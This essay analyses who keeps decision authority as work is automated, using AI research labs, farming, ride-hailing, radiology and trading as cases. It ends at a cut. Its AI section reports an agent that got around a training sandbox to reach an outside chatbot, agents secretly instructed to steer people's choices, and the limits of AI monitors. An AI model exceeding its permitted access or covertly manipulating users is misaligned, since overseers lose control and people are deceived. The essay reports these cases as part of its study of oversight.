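About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, far too many for people to watch. Monitoring software checks their session transcripts and flags about 100,000 a week as potentially harmful. Other software filters and summarizes these, and people read about 50.

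Those 50 are 0.05% of the flagged transcripts. Since the software flags only one or two transcripts in every thousand, the total must be between 50 and 100 million a week, and people read at most one in a million. These figures cover only dedicated safety review on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. Engineers see much more of the agents' work when they approve code or results, although Anthropic has warned that teams may accept changes they don't fully understand.

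Reading 50 transcripts could be enough if the software reliably picked out the most serious ones, but if it ranked a dangerous case 60th, nobody would read it. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the summarization and human review steps, and that AI monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they check.

At Anthropic, an AI reviewer also checks the quality of every proposed code change before it is merged. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that skilled engineers had missed and that led to past incidents on the company's website claude.ai.

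### Who chooses what to investigate

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Experiments suggest why companies still need people for some of these decisions.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which AI agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

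Another Anthropic study tested Claude's judgment during research projects. Claude was given the work leading up to 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unproductive direction, and it proposed a next step for each. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose choice was better. The best model beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude was therefore useful for spotting a colleague's mistakes, but the study doesn't show that it had better judgment overall.

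Anthropic says that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals, and that people are better at judging which problems matter and which results to trust. But it says this judgment might be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire.

If companies have people set the direction of research mainly because models are bad at it, they may stop doing so when the models improve. People could also keep making the final choice but lose much of their influence over it to AI. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants had AI agents with secret instructions to favor one option, and 86% of the time they chose that option. How much the agents changed participants' choices depends on how often they would have chosen the same option unaided.

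### Stopping the machines

The best evidence that people still control the largest decisions is that they have stopped or delayed valuable work. In August 2026 OpenAI suspended a major training run over cybersecurity risks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other workloads also had to wait until the company moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access.

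OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access. Monitoring software automatically stops a job if it detects that the model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also use a central system to halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

That limit does not include the time people take to decide. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A faster stop control would have saved little of that time unless the reviewer had also decided sooner.

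Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first and was not responding to an incident. He calls the delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

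Forecasters at the AI Futures Project were less impressed, estimating that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI R&D as soon as possible. Even a delay too short to make anyone much safer can show that executives are able to hold back a training run at some cost to the company. It is weaker evidence that they control the choices agents make in millions of sessions a week.

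Companies are also considering rules that would apply before anyone has to intervene. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies stop at agreed levels of model capability until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), says the suggested measure, how well a model predicts text after pretraining, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For instance, it leaves out what the model learns from reinforcement learning.

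### Why the last human steps become the costliest to keep

As AI speeds up everything else, the remaining human steps take up a growing share of the time. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, describes this effect. If a share $p$ of the original time goes to steps that become $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Suppose people spend 80 hours of a 100-hour research project on execution, 15 on review and 5 on decisions. AI then takes over these tasks one at a time and does each 20 times faster.

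| What AI does | Execution (hours) | Review (hours) | Decisions (hours) | Total (hours) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| Execution | 4 | 15 | 5 | 24 | 4.2 |
| Execution and review | 4 | 0.75 | 5 | 9.75 | 10.3 |
| Everything | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 5 | 20 |

In each of the first three rows, people spend five hours on decisions. Automating those decisions at the start would have shortened the project by less than 5%, but once AI does the rest of the work, automating them cuts the remaining time almost in half.

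The company would have time to keep people in charge. If people doubled the time they spent on decisions to 10 hours, the project would still take less than 15 hours instead of 100. But a rival could finish in five hours, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition to push people out.

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so a session without waits would finish in about a fifth of the time. The company as a whole would speed up less, because an engineer can work on one session while others wait, and experiments also need scarce computing power.

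The same reasoning casts doubt on the eightfold rise in code. Kwa, a researcher at the independent evaluator METR, points out that faster coding can raise output only so far if other work strictly limits what people can finish. If that other work used to take half their time, faster coding could at most double their output. Either the other work has become faster too, or much of the extra code contributes less to research than the old code did.

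### Jobs at AI companies

None of these figures shows whether staff numbers fell. Code per engineer can rise eightfold whether a company is hiring or laying people off. One Anthropic employee still worked there after writing no code for about five months, even though coding had been a central part of the job.

Some of the agents' work also did not replace human labor. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cites them as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done, so they should not be counted as four years of lost employment.

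### What outsiders can check

Companies publish these figures voluntarily, at irregular intervals and with their own definitions. Anthropic reports how autonomously AI works across its R&D, while OpenAI reports how often agents succeed at particular kinds of task, so readers can't use the figures to compare how much work each company has handed to AI. Anthropic may also have mixed motives for reporting high automation. It was preparing to sell shares in late 2026, and high figures could attract investors, but they also support Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down.

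METR examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data and staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. METR also found that AI mainly assisted researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. This supports the companies' account of who directs the research, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

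Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to set a standard for what companies must disclose about handoff, with independent examiners to verify the disclosures. One measure they propose is how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals from agents. Apollo already tests companies' monitoring software and might be one of the examiners, so it has an interest in the outcome. Pistillo and colleagues also want each company to list the decisions that only people may authorize. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which ones.

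## Where employment and decision authority moved in opposite directions

Machines replaced most of the people who worked on American farms, but the farmers who remained still decided what to grow. Farming has a much longer record of automation than AI companies, where it is unclear whether automation has eliminated jobs.

### Farming: fewer people, who still choose

Farms provided 32.6% of American jobs in 1910, 12.2% in 1950 and 1.6% in 2017, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service (2022). Between 1948 and 2017, hours of farm labor fell by 83% while output rose by nearly 187%, so an hour of work produced almost 17 times as much in 2017 as in 1948. The service's *Farm Labor* counts 9.9 million farmworkers in 1950 and 3.2 million in 2000. The decline ended around 1990, and hired jobs in agriculture grew by 10% between 2010 and 2024.

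A combine harvester does the work of many people with scythes, but it doesn't choose the crop or the day of the harvest. Data on ownership and contracts provide indirect evidence that farmers kept these choices. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Farm Structure and Contracting* reports that 97% of US farms are family farms, where a producer and relatives own most of the business. Only about 6% of farms used contracts to sell or produce their output in 2024. These farms tend to be large, however, and 26% of the value of production was under contract.

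What a farmer gives up depends on the type of contract. A marketing contract sets the price or a pricing formula, the quantity, the quality and the delivery schedule. The farmer still owns the crop, supplies everything needed to grow it and faces little interference from the buyer. Under a production contract, the contracting company usually owns the commodity. In livestock farming, it typically pays the farmer a fee and supplies the young animals, feed, veterinary care and transport, often with guidelines for raising the animals.

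Most American poultry, eggs and hogs come from farms with production contracts. These farmers may work in their own barns and employ their own staff, but they have given up many of the decisions that other farmers make. That authority went to the people who run meat companies, so automation alone can't explain the loss. The loss of authority also doesn't seem to be spreading steadily. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Farmers’ Use of Contracts Has Declined Over Last 25 Years* finds that the share of farms using contracts fell between 1996 and 2020, while the share of output under contract stayed fairly stable.

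Locked software is a more direct threat to farmers' authority. John Deere makes the only tools that can perform every electronic repair on its equipment, and it used to provide them only to authorized dealers. A farmer whose machine shut down over an emissions fault might need a dealer to restart it. This meant the dealer could determine when a harvester ran, even though the farmer still chose when to harvest.

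The FTC, a US competition regulator, and several states sued Deere, alleging that this arrangement caused delays and raised costs. Under a settlement announced in July 2026, Deere must offer farmers and independent mechanics the same repair resources as its dealers for ten years, including the ability to clear fault codes and pair new electronic parts with a machine. Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers* (2026) notes that Deere had already agreed in April to pay farmers $99 million in a separate case. However, Deere needs another company's approval for some of the software and has no fixed deadline for getting it, according to Western Ag Network's *Farmers Gain New Repair Rights in Deere Settlement*.

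Farming is therefore one of the sectors that lost jobs while people kept decision authority, but far fewer people now hold it. The number of self-employed and family farmworkers fell from 7.6 million in 1950 to 2.06 million in 2000. Some of those who left were relatives with little say in running the farm, but others had run farms themselves and gave up that authority when they left.

### Drivers and warehouse workers: software as the manager

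Ride-hailing, delivery and warehouse companies still need many workers and use software to manage them. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on this practice and identifies six ways employers use algorithms to control workers.

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Restricting | Food-delivery apps show couriers only some of the available shifts and orders |
| Recommending | Amazon's software stores goods wherever there is space, so warehouse workers depend on it to find them |
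| Recording | Handheld scanners measure how long a warehouse worker spends searching a bin |
| Rating | Customers score drivers, and the app averages the scores |
| Replacing | Platforms automatically remove drivers whose ratings fall too low |
| Rewarding | Apps reward approved behavior immediately, sometimes through game-like features |

Long before factories had algorithms, the speed of the assembly line set the pace of work. Software can extend this control to people who work alone and out of a supervisor's sight, and it can respond to each of them separately. In one warehouse, software alerted a manager when a worker's score stayed low, and the manager was supposed to redirect that worker. The manager was still involved, but the software selected which workers the manager would speak to.

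The best recent evidence on drivers comes from *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which used data protection law to obtain Uber's records of 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. Uber originally charged passengers by time and distance and kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. Drivers never set the fare, but they could predict what a trip would pay. In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It also stopped showing drivers what passengers paid and barred them from asking.

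To measure how much this disrupted drivers' plans, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as its distance and the time of day. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, far worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips. Drivers could probably relearn which trips were worth taking, but what they learned would hold only until Uber changed the formula again.

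Average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job, fell from £22.20 in the year before Uber introduced dynamic pricing to £19.06 the year after, adjusted for inflation. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour. These drivers volunteered their data through a workers' rights group, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The researchers also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes in those years.

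Drivers can choose their hours and decline trips, but fear of being penalized can limit their authority over individual trips. Several drivers told Binns and colleagues that they accepted bad jobs because they suspected the app of sending fewer offers to people who refused. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in which drivers in a dozen countries said they took unsafe rides to protect their ratings.

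Software can also end a worker's job. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. If these reports are accurate, roughly 15 in 100 respondents lost access to their income over something they had not done. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

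The EU's new Platform Work Directive allows only a person to suspend or dismiss a platform worker. All but four member states missed the December 2, 2026 deadline to write it into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The directive also gives workers a right to human review of significant decisions (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). A platform could technically comply with these rules by hiring someone to approve hundreds of dismissals a day.

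The evidence on employment is much weaker. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and Uber has around 100,000 drivers in Britain, but these single counts can't show a trend. Uber's own workforce has grown from zero, but many of its drivers might have come from taxi and minicab firms, in which case the number of driving jobs would have grown less. Without consistent employment figures over time for drivers or warehouse workers, we can only provisionally count them as cases of more jobs and less authority.

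Companies outside the platform economy also use this kind of software. In a survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* found that 90% of American firms and 79% of firms in four European countries used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. The definition is broad enough to include shift-planning software. Only 14% of firms across all six countries used tools to punish poor performance. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) finds that most current systems assist managers rather than decide for them, though they often make work more intense.

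### Radiology: more doctors, who check the software

The number of practicing radiologists in the United States rose by 12% between 2010 and 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. That was only slightly faster than population growth, so the number per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 to 11.5. These figures predate today's AI models, but later evidence also suggests growth. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, and Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) reports that demand for scans exceeds what the workforce can meet.

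Radiologists still decide what a scan shows. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford center for AI in medical imaging, says that software for detecting abnormalities can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which detections are real. In the signing office, by contrast, people save time by accepting whatever appears on the screen.

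Langlotz's description doesn't show how often radiologists reject the software's findings, or how often they are right to. Their position may also change as the software does more. Wu (2026) writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that some systems now draft preliminary interpretations, and warns that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognize a mistake. Many of today's radiologists, like the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, learned their job before such software arrived, but new trainees may learn theirs while using it.

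### The sectors side by side

The table lists who mostly makes each kind of decision. A question mark means the evidence is missing or too thin to fill the cell.

| Sector | Employment | Setting goals | Setting rules | Deciding single cases | Overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US farming without production contracts | Fell until about 1990, then stabilized | Farmers | Farmers | Farmers | Farmers, but dealers controlled some repairs |
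| US poultry and hog farming under contract | ? | Meat companies | Meat companies | Farmers, within guidelines | ? |
| Ride-hailing and delivery | ? | Platforms | Platforms | Software; drivers can decline at some risk | Platforms, sometimes under legal pressure |
| Warehouses | ? | Companies | Companies | Software and managers | ? |
| US radiology | Rose 12%, 2010–2022 | ? | ? | Radiologists | Radiologists, but how often is unknown |
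| Trading firms | ? | Owners and executives | Researchers and risk managers | Software | Traders and risk managers, sometimes too late |
| Moderation at Meta | Contractors' jobs falling | Executives | Policy staff, with models filling gaps | Increasingly models | Meta's staff and the Oversight Board |
| Advertising on Meta | ? | Advertisers, from Meta's list | Increasingly Meta | Software | Advertisers can stop a campaign but exclude less |
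| AI research | ? | People | Mostly people | Agents for small choices, people for large ones | Executives and staff |

Six of the nine employment cells contain question marks. For trading, advertising and AI research, the evidence on jobs is too weak to assign a row in the earlier table of four combinations. The evidence on authority is better, and would put trading firms and AI companies in the column where people keep most of their authority and advertisers in the column where they lose it.

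Content moderation is the closest example of a sector losing both jobs and decision authority, but an imperfect one because Meta's contractors had little authority to lose.

### Why jobs and authority separate

Employment depends on how much customers want and how much each worker can produce. If $Y$ is output and $a$ is output per hour, the hours of work a sector needs are

$$L = \frac{Y}{a}$$

In American farming, output per worker ($a$) rose almost 17-fold between 1948 and 2017, while total output ($Y$) not quite tripled. Most of the jobs disappeared because demand for food grew much more slowly than productivity. In radiology, an aging population needs more scans, and AI has not yet raised each doctor's output enough to keep up. Neither $Y$ nor $a$ measures who makes the decisions.

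Whether a company lets a person decide single cases depends more on what mistakes cost it. Suppose software is wrong with probability $q$, a reviewer catches a share $d$ of its errors, and each uncaught error costs the company $H$. If a review costs $c$, it pays for itself when

$$q\,d\,H > c$$

The numbers below are invented.

| Decision | $q$ | $d$ | $H$ | Value of review ($qdH$) | Cost of review ($c$) |
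|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a scan | 2% | 60% | $20,000 | $240 | $40 |
| Assigning a driver to a passenger | 10% | 50% | $3 | $0.15 | $1 |
| Deactivating a driver | 40% | 75% | $50 | $15 | $25 |
| Deactivating a driver, with $500 compensation for mistakes | 40% | 75% | $550 | $165 | $25 |

A hospital would pay for a radiologist's attention because a missed tumor could harm a patient and lead to a lawsuit. A ride-hailing company wouldn't pay someone to approve each pickup, since a poor match costs it very little. Deactivation is more troubling because the driver might lose thousands of dollars, while the company loses only $50 if it can easily find a replacement. The company therefore skips the review, even though the software is wrong 40% of the time. Compensation would shift part of the driver's loss to the company. Large fines, like the one in the Netherlands, could have a similar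 effect.

The time people spend on each decision matters most when decisions are small and frequent, so trading firms and AI companies leave small choices to software and have people make the large ones.

A company can cut $c$ by giving the reviewer less time, which will usually reduce $d$ as well. A sensible company would stop cutting when the extra errors cost more than the time saved. But if it keeps a reviewer mainly because the law or its customers require a responsible person, it may need only a name on the form. Liability then protects the reviewer's job but not their authority. In the OECD survey, unclear accountability for wrong decisions was managers' most common concern, reported by 28% of those whose firms used the tools.

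People who bear the losses from a decision don't always get to make it. Independent farmers own their crops, make the decisions, and lose money if the harvest fails. Uber's drivers lose money whenever they wait without a passenger, because the company doesn't pay for that time, but Uber decides how many drivers to recruit and how to distribute the trips. Meta's new terms similarly make advertisers responsible for changes that its software makes to their ads. In both cases, a company with a strong bargaining position can keep control of the decisions and pass on some of the losses from bad ones.

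### Does employment predict authority?

In these sectors, changes in employment don't track changes in workers' decision authority. Employment fell in both farming and content moderation, but farmers kept wide authority, while moderators had little and lost some of it. If the number of platform drivers is rising, as seems likely, then drivers and radiologists are both growing occupations, but they have very different control over their work.

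Farming, ride-hailing and radiology were chosen because they seemed likely to fill different cells of the table, and anyone who picks one example for each cell will find no correlation between employment and authority. The examples show that these combinations exist, or probably exist, but not how common they are. Employment and authority might still fall together in most sectors.

Changes within a sector are somewhat more informative because they depend less on which sectors are in the table. American farm employment had been stable for decades when the FTC sued Deere over its repair software. Uber's 2023 pricing change left drivers knowing much less about their pay, at a time when they were complaining that the company had recruited too many of them. Someone watching for a fall in employment would have missed both changes.

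## Who gains the authority: engineers, owners, platforms or machines

Farmers clearly lost authority to John Deere's dealers when the dealers controlled the software that restarted a harvester. When software makes the decision itself, it is harder to say who gains authority. It may move to the people who design the software, own it or run the platform that uses it. Or perhaps nobody gains it, because even the people who built the system don't control what it decides.

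### From officials to system designers

Dutch student grants once depended heavily on the official who handled the application. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car might decide he could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how officials lost this discretion.

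Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the students' forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected.

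Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. Laws contain vague terms, and someone has to define them precisely before a computer can apply them. The designers of the student-grant system did this for travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. That interpretation had applied to every applicant, whereas an official who misread the law would have affected only the applicants she handled.

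When the Netherlands automated speeding fines, the legislature took away some of prosecutors' discretion, and programmers had no power to restore it. Before 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the system introduced that year, cameras photograph license plates, a computer sends out fixed fines, and the law no longer allows that reduction.

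Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed laws, and leave open whether it applies to teaching or policing. Their account also describes software whose rules people wrote.

### Why managers preferred one machine tool to another

The Dutch agencies changed gradually, without an open debate about whether they should, but some managers in American machine shops specifically wanted to reduce machinists' authority. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) compares two ways of automating machine tools, which cut metal parts to shape. With record-playback, which General Electric (GE) and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and replaying the tape produced copies. With numerical control, a programmer in an office turned the drawing into coded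 instructions, and in theory the machinist only had to load the metal and press start.

Record-playback and numerical control both automated the cutting, but record-playback left the machinist in charge of how to do it. Potential customers who saw record-playback showed little interest. One wanted a machine that would "do what we say, not what we do". A GE engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that numerical control gave management firm control of the process.

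Managers had other reasons for choosing numerical control over record-playback. The US Air Force wanted complex aircraft parts that record-playback couldn't produce, and the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. Noble acknowledges this, but emphasizes managers' desire for control because other accounts usually leave it out. A numerical-control specialist objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Noble's argument doesn't work for the machine-tool industry. Noble's interviews are good evidence of what some managers and engineers wanted, but they can't show that record-playback would have succeeded if those people had wanted something else.

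Managers also gained less control than they had hoped. Tools wore down and castings varied, so machinists still had to be able to adjust the speed of the cut. In some shops they routinely ran the machines at 70% of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming 130% of the speed they wanted, which gave them 91% of it if machinists kept running at 70%. Locking the controls kept machinists from slowing the work, but also from correcting faults.

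Factories with the same kind of machine could give authority over it to different people. In the late 1970s, managers at GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, did not let operators edit the programs on its newest computer-controlled tools. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely edited such programs, and the factory kept the corrected version once a programmer had approved it. The Norwegian metalworkers' union had hired its own computer researchers and won a say in decisions about new technology. In *Automation After the Assembly Line*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) write that computerized machine tools have been replacing semi-skilled workers in the United States since the 1970s. Kongsberg suggests that workers who kept their jobs at the machines did not have to lose authority over them.

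### How few people build trading systems

A very small group can design an important system. MacKenzie (2016), in *A Material Political Economy*, describes Automated Trading Desk, a firm in and around Charleston, South Carolina. It had 23 employees in October 1999 and about 70 in the early 2000s, and at its peak it bought or sold almost one in every ten shares traded in the United States. MacKenzie (2018), in *Material Signals*, reports that nearly all high-frequency trading firms are quite small, although their algorithms make about half of all US share trades.

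Automated trading took authority from the "specialists" of the New York Stock Exchange. Each share had one specialist, who matched buyers with sellers and was the only trader with full access to the list of waiting orders. He could also set his computer to hold an electronic order until he pressed Enter, so he could delay a trade until it suited him. The newer electronic exchanges on which ATD traded had nobody in this position. In 2000 Goldman Sachs paid $6.5 billion for a firm of specialists, and in 2014 it sold its business on the exchange for $30 million.

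ATD's programmers decided how ATD traded, but they didn't take over the specialists' power to make other people wait. Exchanges and regulators set the trading rules for everyone. Even with a tenth of the trading, ATD couldn't control the market, where many outcomes aren't anyone's decision. Its co-founder, David Whitcomb, campaigned for regulators to let share prices move in steps of one cent instead of 6.25 cents. He expected the gap between buying and selling prices, from which ATD made much of its money, to settle at 2.5 or 3 cents. After the change in 2001, the gap fell almost immediately to one cent for most heavily traded shares.

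### Rules that nobody wrote

Whitcomb wrote ATD's first pricing rule himself. It predicted a share's price 30 seconds ahead, and in simplified form it looked like this:

$$\hat{p} = p + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \cdots + b_kx_k$$

Here $p$ is the current price, each $x$ is a signal such as a change in share-index futures, and each $b$ is the weight on that signal. In the first version, the weights were Whitcomb's informed guesses, so he could say exactly why the program predicted that a price would rise. ATD later used around a hundred variables and added a statistical model that estimated whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same.

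Neural networks take this much further. As at the imaginary trading firm, engineers choose the data and the objective, but training determines the weights. There may be millions of them, and nobody may be able to say what rule they add up to. On this view, when a network replaces a trader, authority over individual trades doesn't pass to the engineer, because the engineer doesn't decide them.

Fieldwork in trading firms supports part of this argument. The University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026) announces a book of that name by the sociologist Christian Borch, who conducted more than 200 interviews. Experts used to devise trading strategies, but firms now build models that generate them, and these models are becoming opaque even to their designers. Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, studied one trading firm's efforts to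 explain its neural network's predictions. MacKenzie (2014), in *Be grateful for drizzle*, notes that even with a simpler program, a firm may not know whether it makes money by detecting a big investor's hidden order or by exploiting a more general pattern.

However, people can control a system without being able to explain each of its decisions. A newspaper owner can't state the rule an editor uses to choose the front page, but she can ask for less crime news or hire another editor. Software companies also change the behavior of models they can't fully explain. When Google let advertisers block its automated ads from certain searches, it didn't first need to explain why its models had favored those searches.

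Being able to explain a rule doesn't guarantee control. Whitcomb could state every part of his pricing rule, but he couldn't predict how it would perform. In 1989 a simulation convinced him that it would make money. He later said the simulation had overstated the profits by 200%, and the first live trials lost money after trading costs.

### Three tests of who holds authority

These cases suggest asking who can state the rule a system follows, who can predict the effect of changing it, and who can reverse the result in time. Nobody has validated these questions as a measure of authority, but they distinguish abilities that a word like "control" combines.

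To state a rule, someone has to describe it precisely enough for another person to apply it to a new case and get the same answer as the system. "Maximize profit" wouldn't pass because it is a goal. To show that they can predict the effect of a change, people have to write down a forecast before making the change, and the forecast must turn out to be roughly right. Whitcomb's forecast about one-cent prices would have failed.

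Reversing a result in time depends on how long people take to notice a problem, decide what to do and act, compared with the time $T$ before the harm becomes permanent or unaffordable:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < T$$

At ATD, a young programmer updating an algorithm accidentally swapped a plus sign and a minus sign. The program was supposed to keep its shareholdings near zero, but it doubled them repeatedly. After 52 seconds he realized something was wrong and pressed the stop button, but the firm had already lost $3 million. If the losses were doubling every five seconds, waiting another 20 seconds would have raised them to $48 million. An automatic check would have caught the error much earlier, but ATD had removed it to make its trading faster.

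Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, describe automated markets as tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads quickly. Even if a firm stops its own program in time, it may not stop the trouble the program has set off elsewhere.

To steer a system, a person has to be able to change it and know roughly what the change will do. An observer who can state a rule but do nothing about it isn't steering the system, and neither is someone with a veto who can only reverse results.

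### An ad-ranking model, a moderation model and a trading strategy

The table gives the likely answers for typical systems of each kind, based on how such systems work. A particular company might do better or worse.

| System | Who can state the rule? | Who can predict a change? | Who can reverse the result in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-ranking model | Engineers, for the scoring formula; nobody, for the predictions that go into it | The platform, for averages | The platform can restore a setting, but people have already seen the ads |
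| Moderation model | Policy staff, for the written policy; nobody, for every reading of it | Policy staff, for the kinds of post they test | The platform can restore a post, if somebody notices |
| Trading strategy that people wrote | Its programmers | Its programmers, in part | Traders or automatic limits, if they are fast enough |
| Trading strategy that a network learned | Nobody | Its researchers, in part | Traders or automatic limits, if they are fast enough |

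Suppose an ad platform ranks each ad by its expected value plus a bonus for quality:

$$\text{score} = \text{expected value} + w \times \text{quality}$$

A tent ad has an expected value of $0.60 and a quality rating of 0.5, while a dubious ad for diet pills has an expected value of $0.75 and a rating of 0. If the weight on quality, $w$, is 0.2, the tent ad scores 0.70 and loses. If an engineer raises $w$ to 0.4, it scores 0.80 and wins. She can state this rule and predict that the change will favor better ads. But a learned model produced the $0.60 estimate, and she may be unable to explain why it wasn't $0.40. The platform's staff therefore have authority over the trade-off between money and quality, but not over every prediction that determines which ad a particular person sees.

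In content moderation, noticing a mistake is often the hardest part. A platform can restore a post within seconds but may take weeks to discover an error like the misread slang word. If the post announced a demonstration, the event may be over by then, and restoring the post won't help anyone attend.

The two rows for trading show that who gains authority depends heavily on how a firm develops its strategy. In the mid-1990s, ATD's staff sat beside successful traders on the Nasdaq market, asked them why they bought and sold, and programmed similar reasoning. For example, if certain dealers lowered their bids for a share, those traders sold it as fast as they could. ATD's programmers could explain such a rule to anyone, but a network that learned from the same data might find a more profitable pattern that nobody at the firm could explain.

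Both views are therefore partly right. People at these companies still set the goals and the main rules, and can usually shut a system down. But people no longer write many of the smaller rules or decide the individual cases those rules settle. Customers are worse off than either view suggests, because an advertiser or a person whose post disappears can rarely say which rule was applied, predict a change or reverse the result without help.

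### Who can make a change and who can order it

The engineer who raises $w$ may have no right to decide what it should be. Owners and executives can order her to change it, forbid her to change it, or replace her. Hans Trechsel, an engineer at the machine-tool company Gisholt, designed a record-playback system that machinists could use themselves on the shop floor. Giddings and Lewis, a major maker of numerical-control equipment, then bought Gisholt and shelved the system.

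ATD's first two programmers were in a stronger position because they took half their pay in shares and later helped run the firm. The owners still made the final decisions. Citigroup bought ATD in 2007 for $680 million and in 2016 sold its remaining trading business to the hedge fund Citadel, which closed it.

Executives may still depend on engineers to tell them what is possible. Suppose an executive asks for fewer diet-pill ads and the engineers reply that this would reduce revenue by 4%. If she can't check the figure and drops the idea, the engineers have real authority over the decision, much like the well-informed subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model. She could regain some of that authority by having a second team make its own estimate.

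Owners of a system can also gain authority over people outside the company, as Meta did when it removed advertisers' placement controls. Something similar happened with numerical control when the Air Force pushed the industry to adopt APT, a programming language that suited aircraft companies with large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Smaller shops that wanted military contracts had to adopt it too, and those that couldn't afford it couldn't get that work.

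### People who configure AI agents

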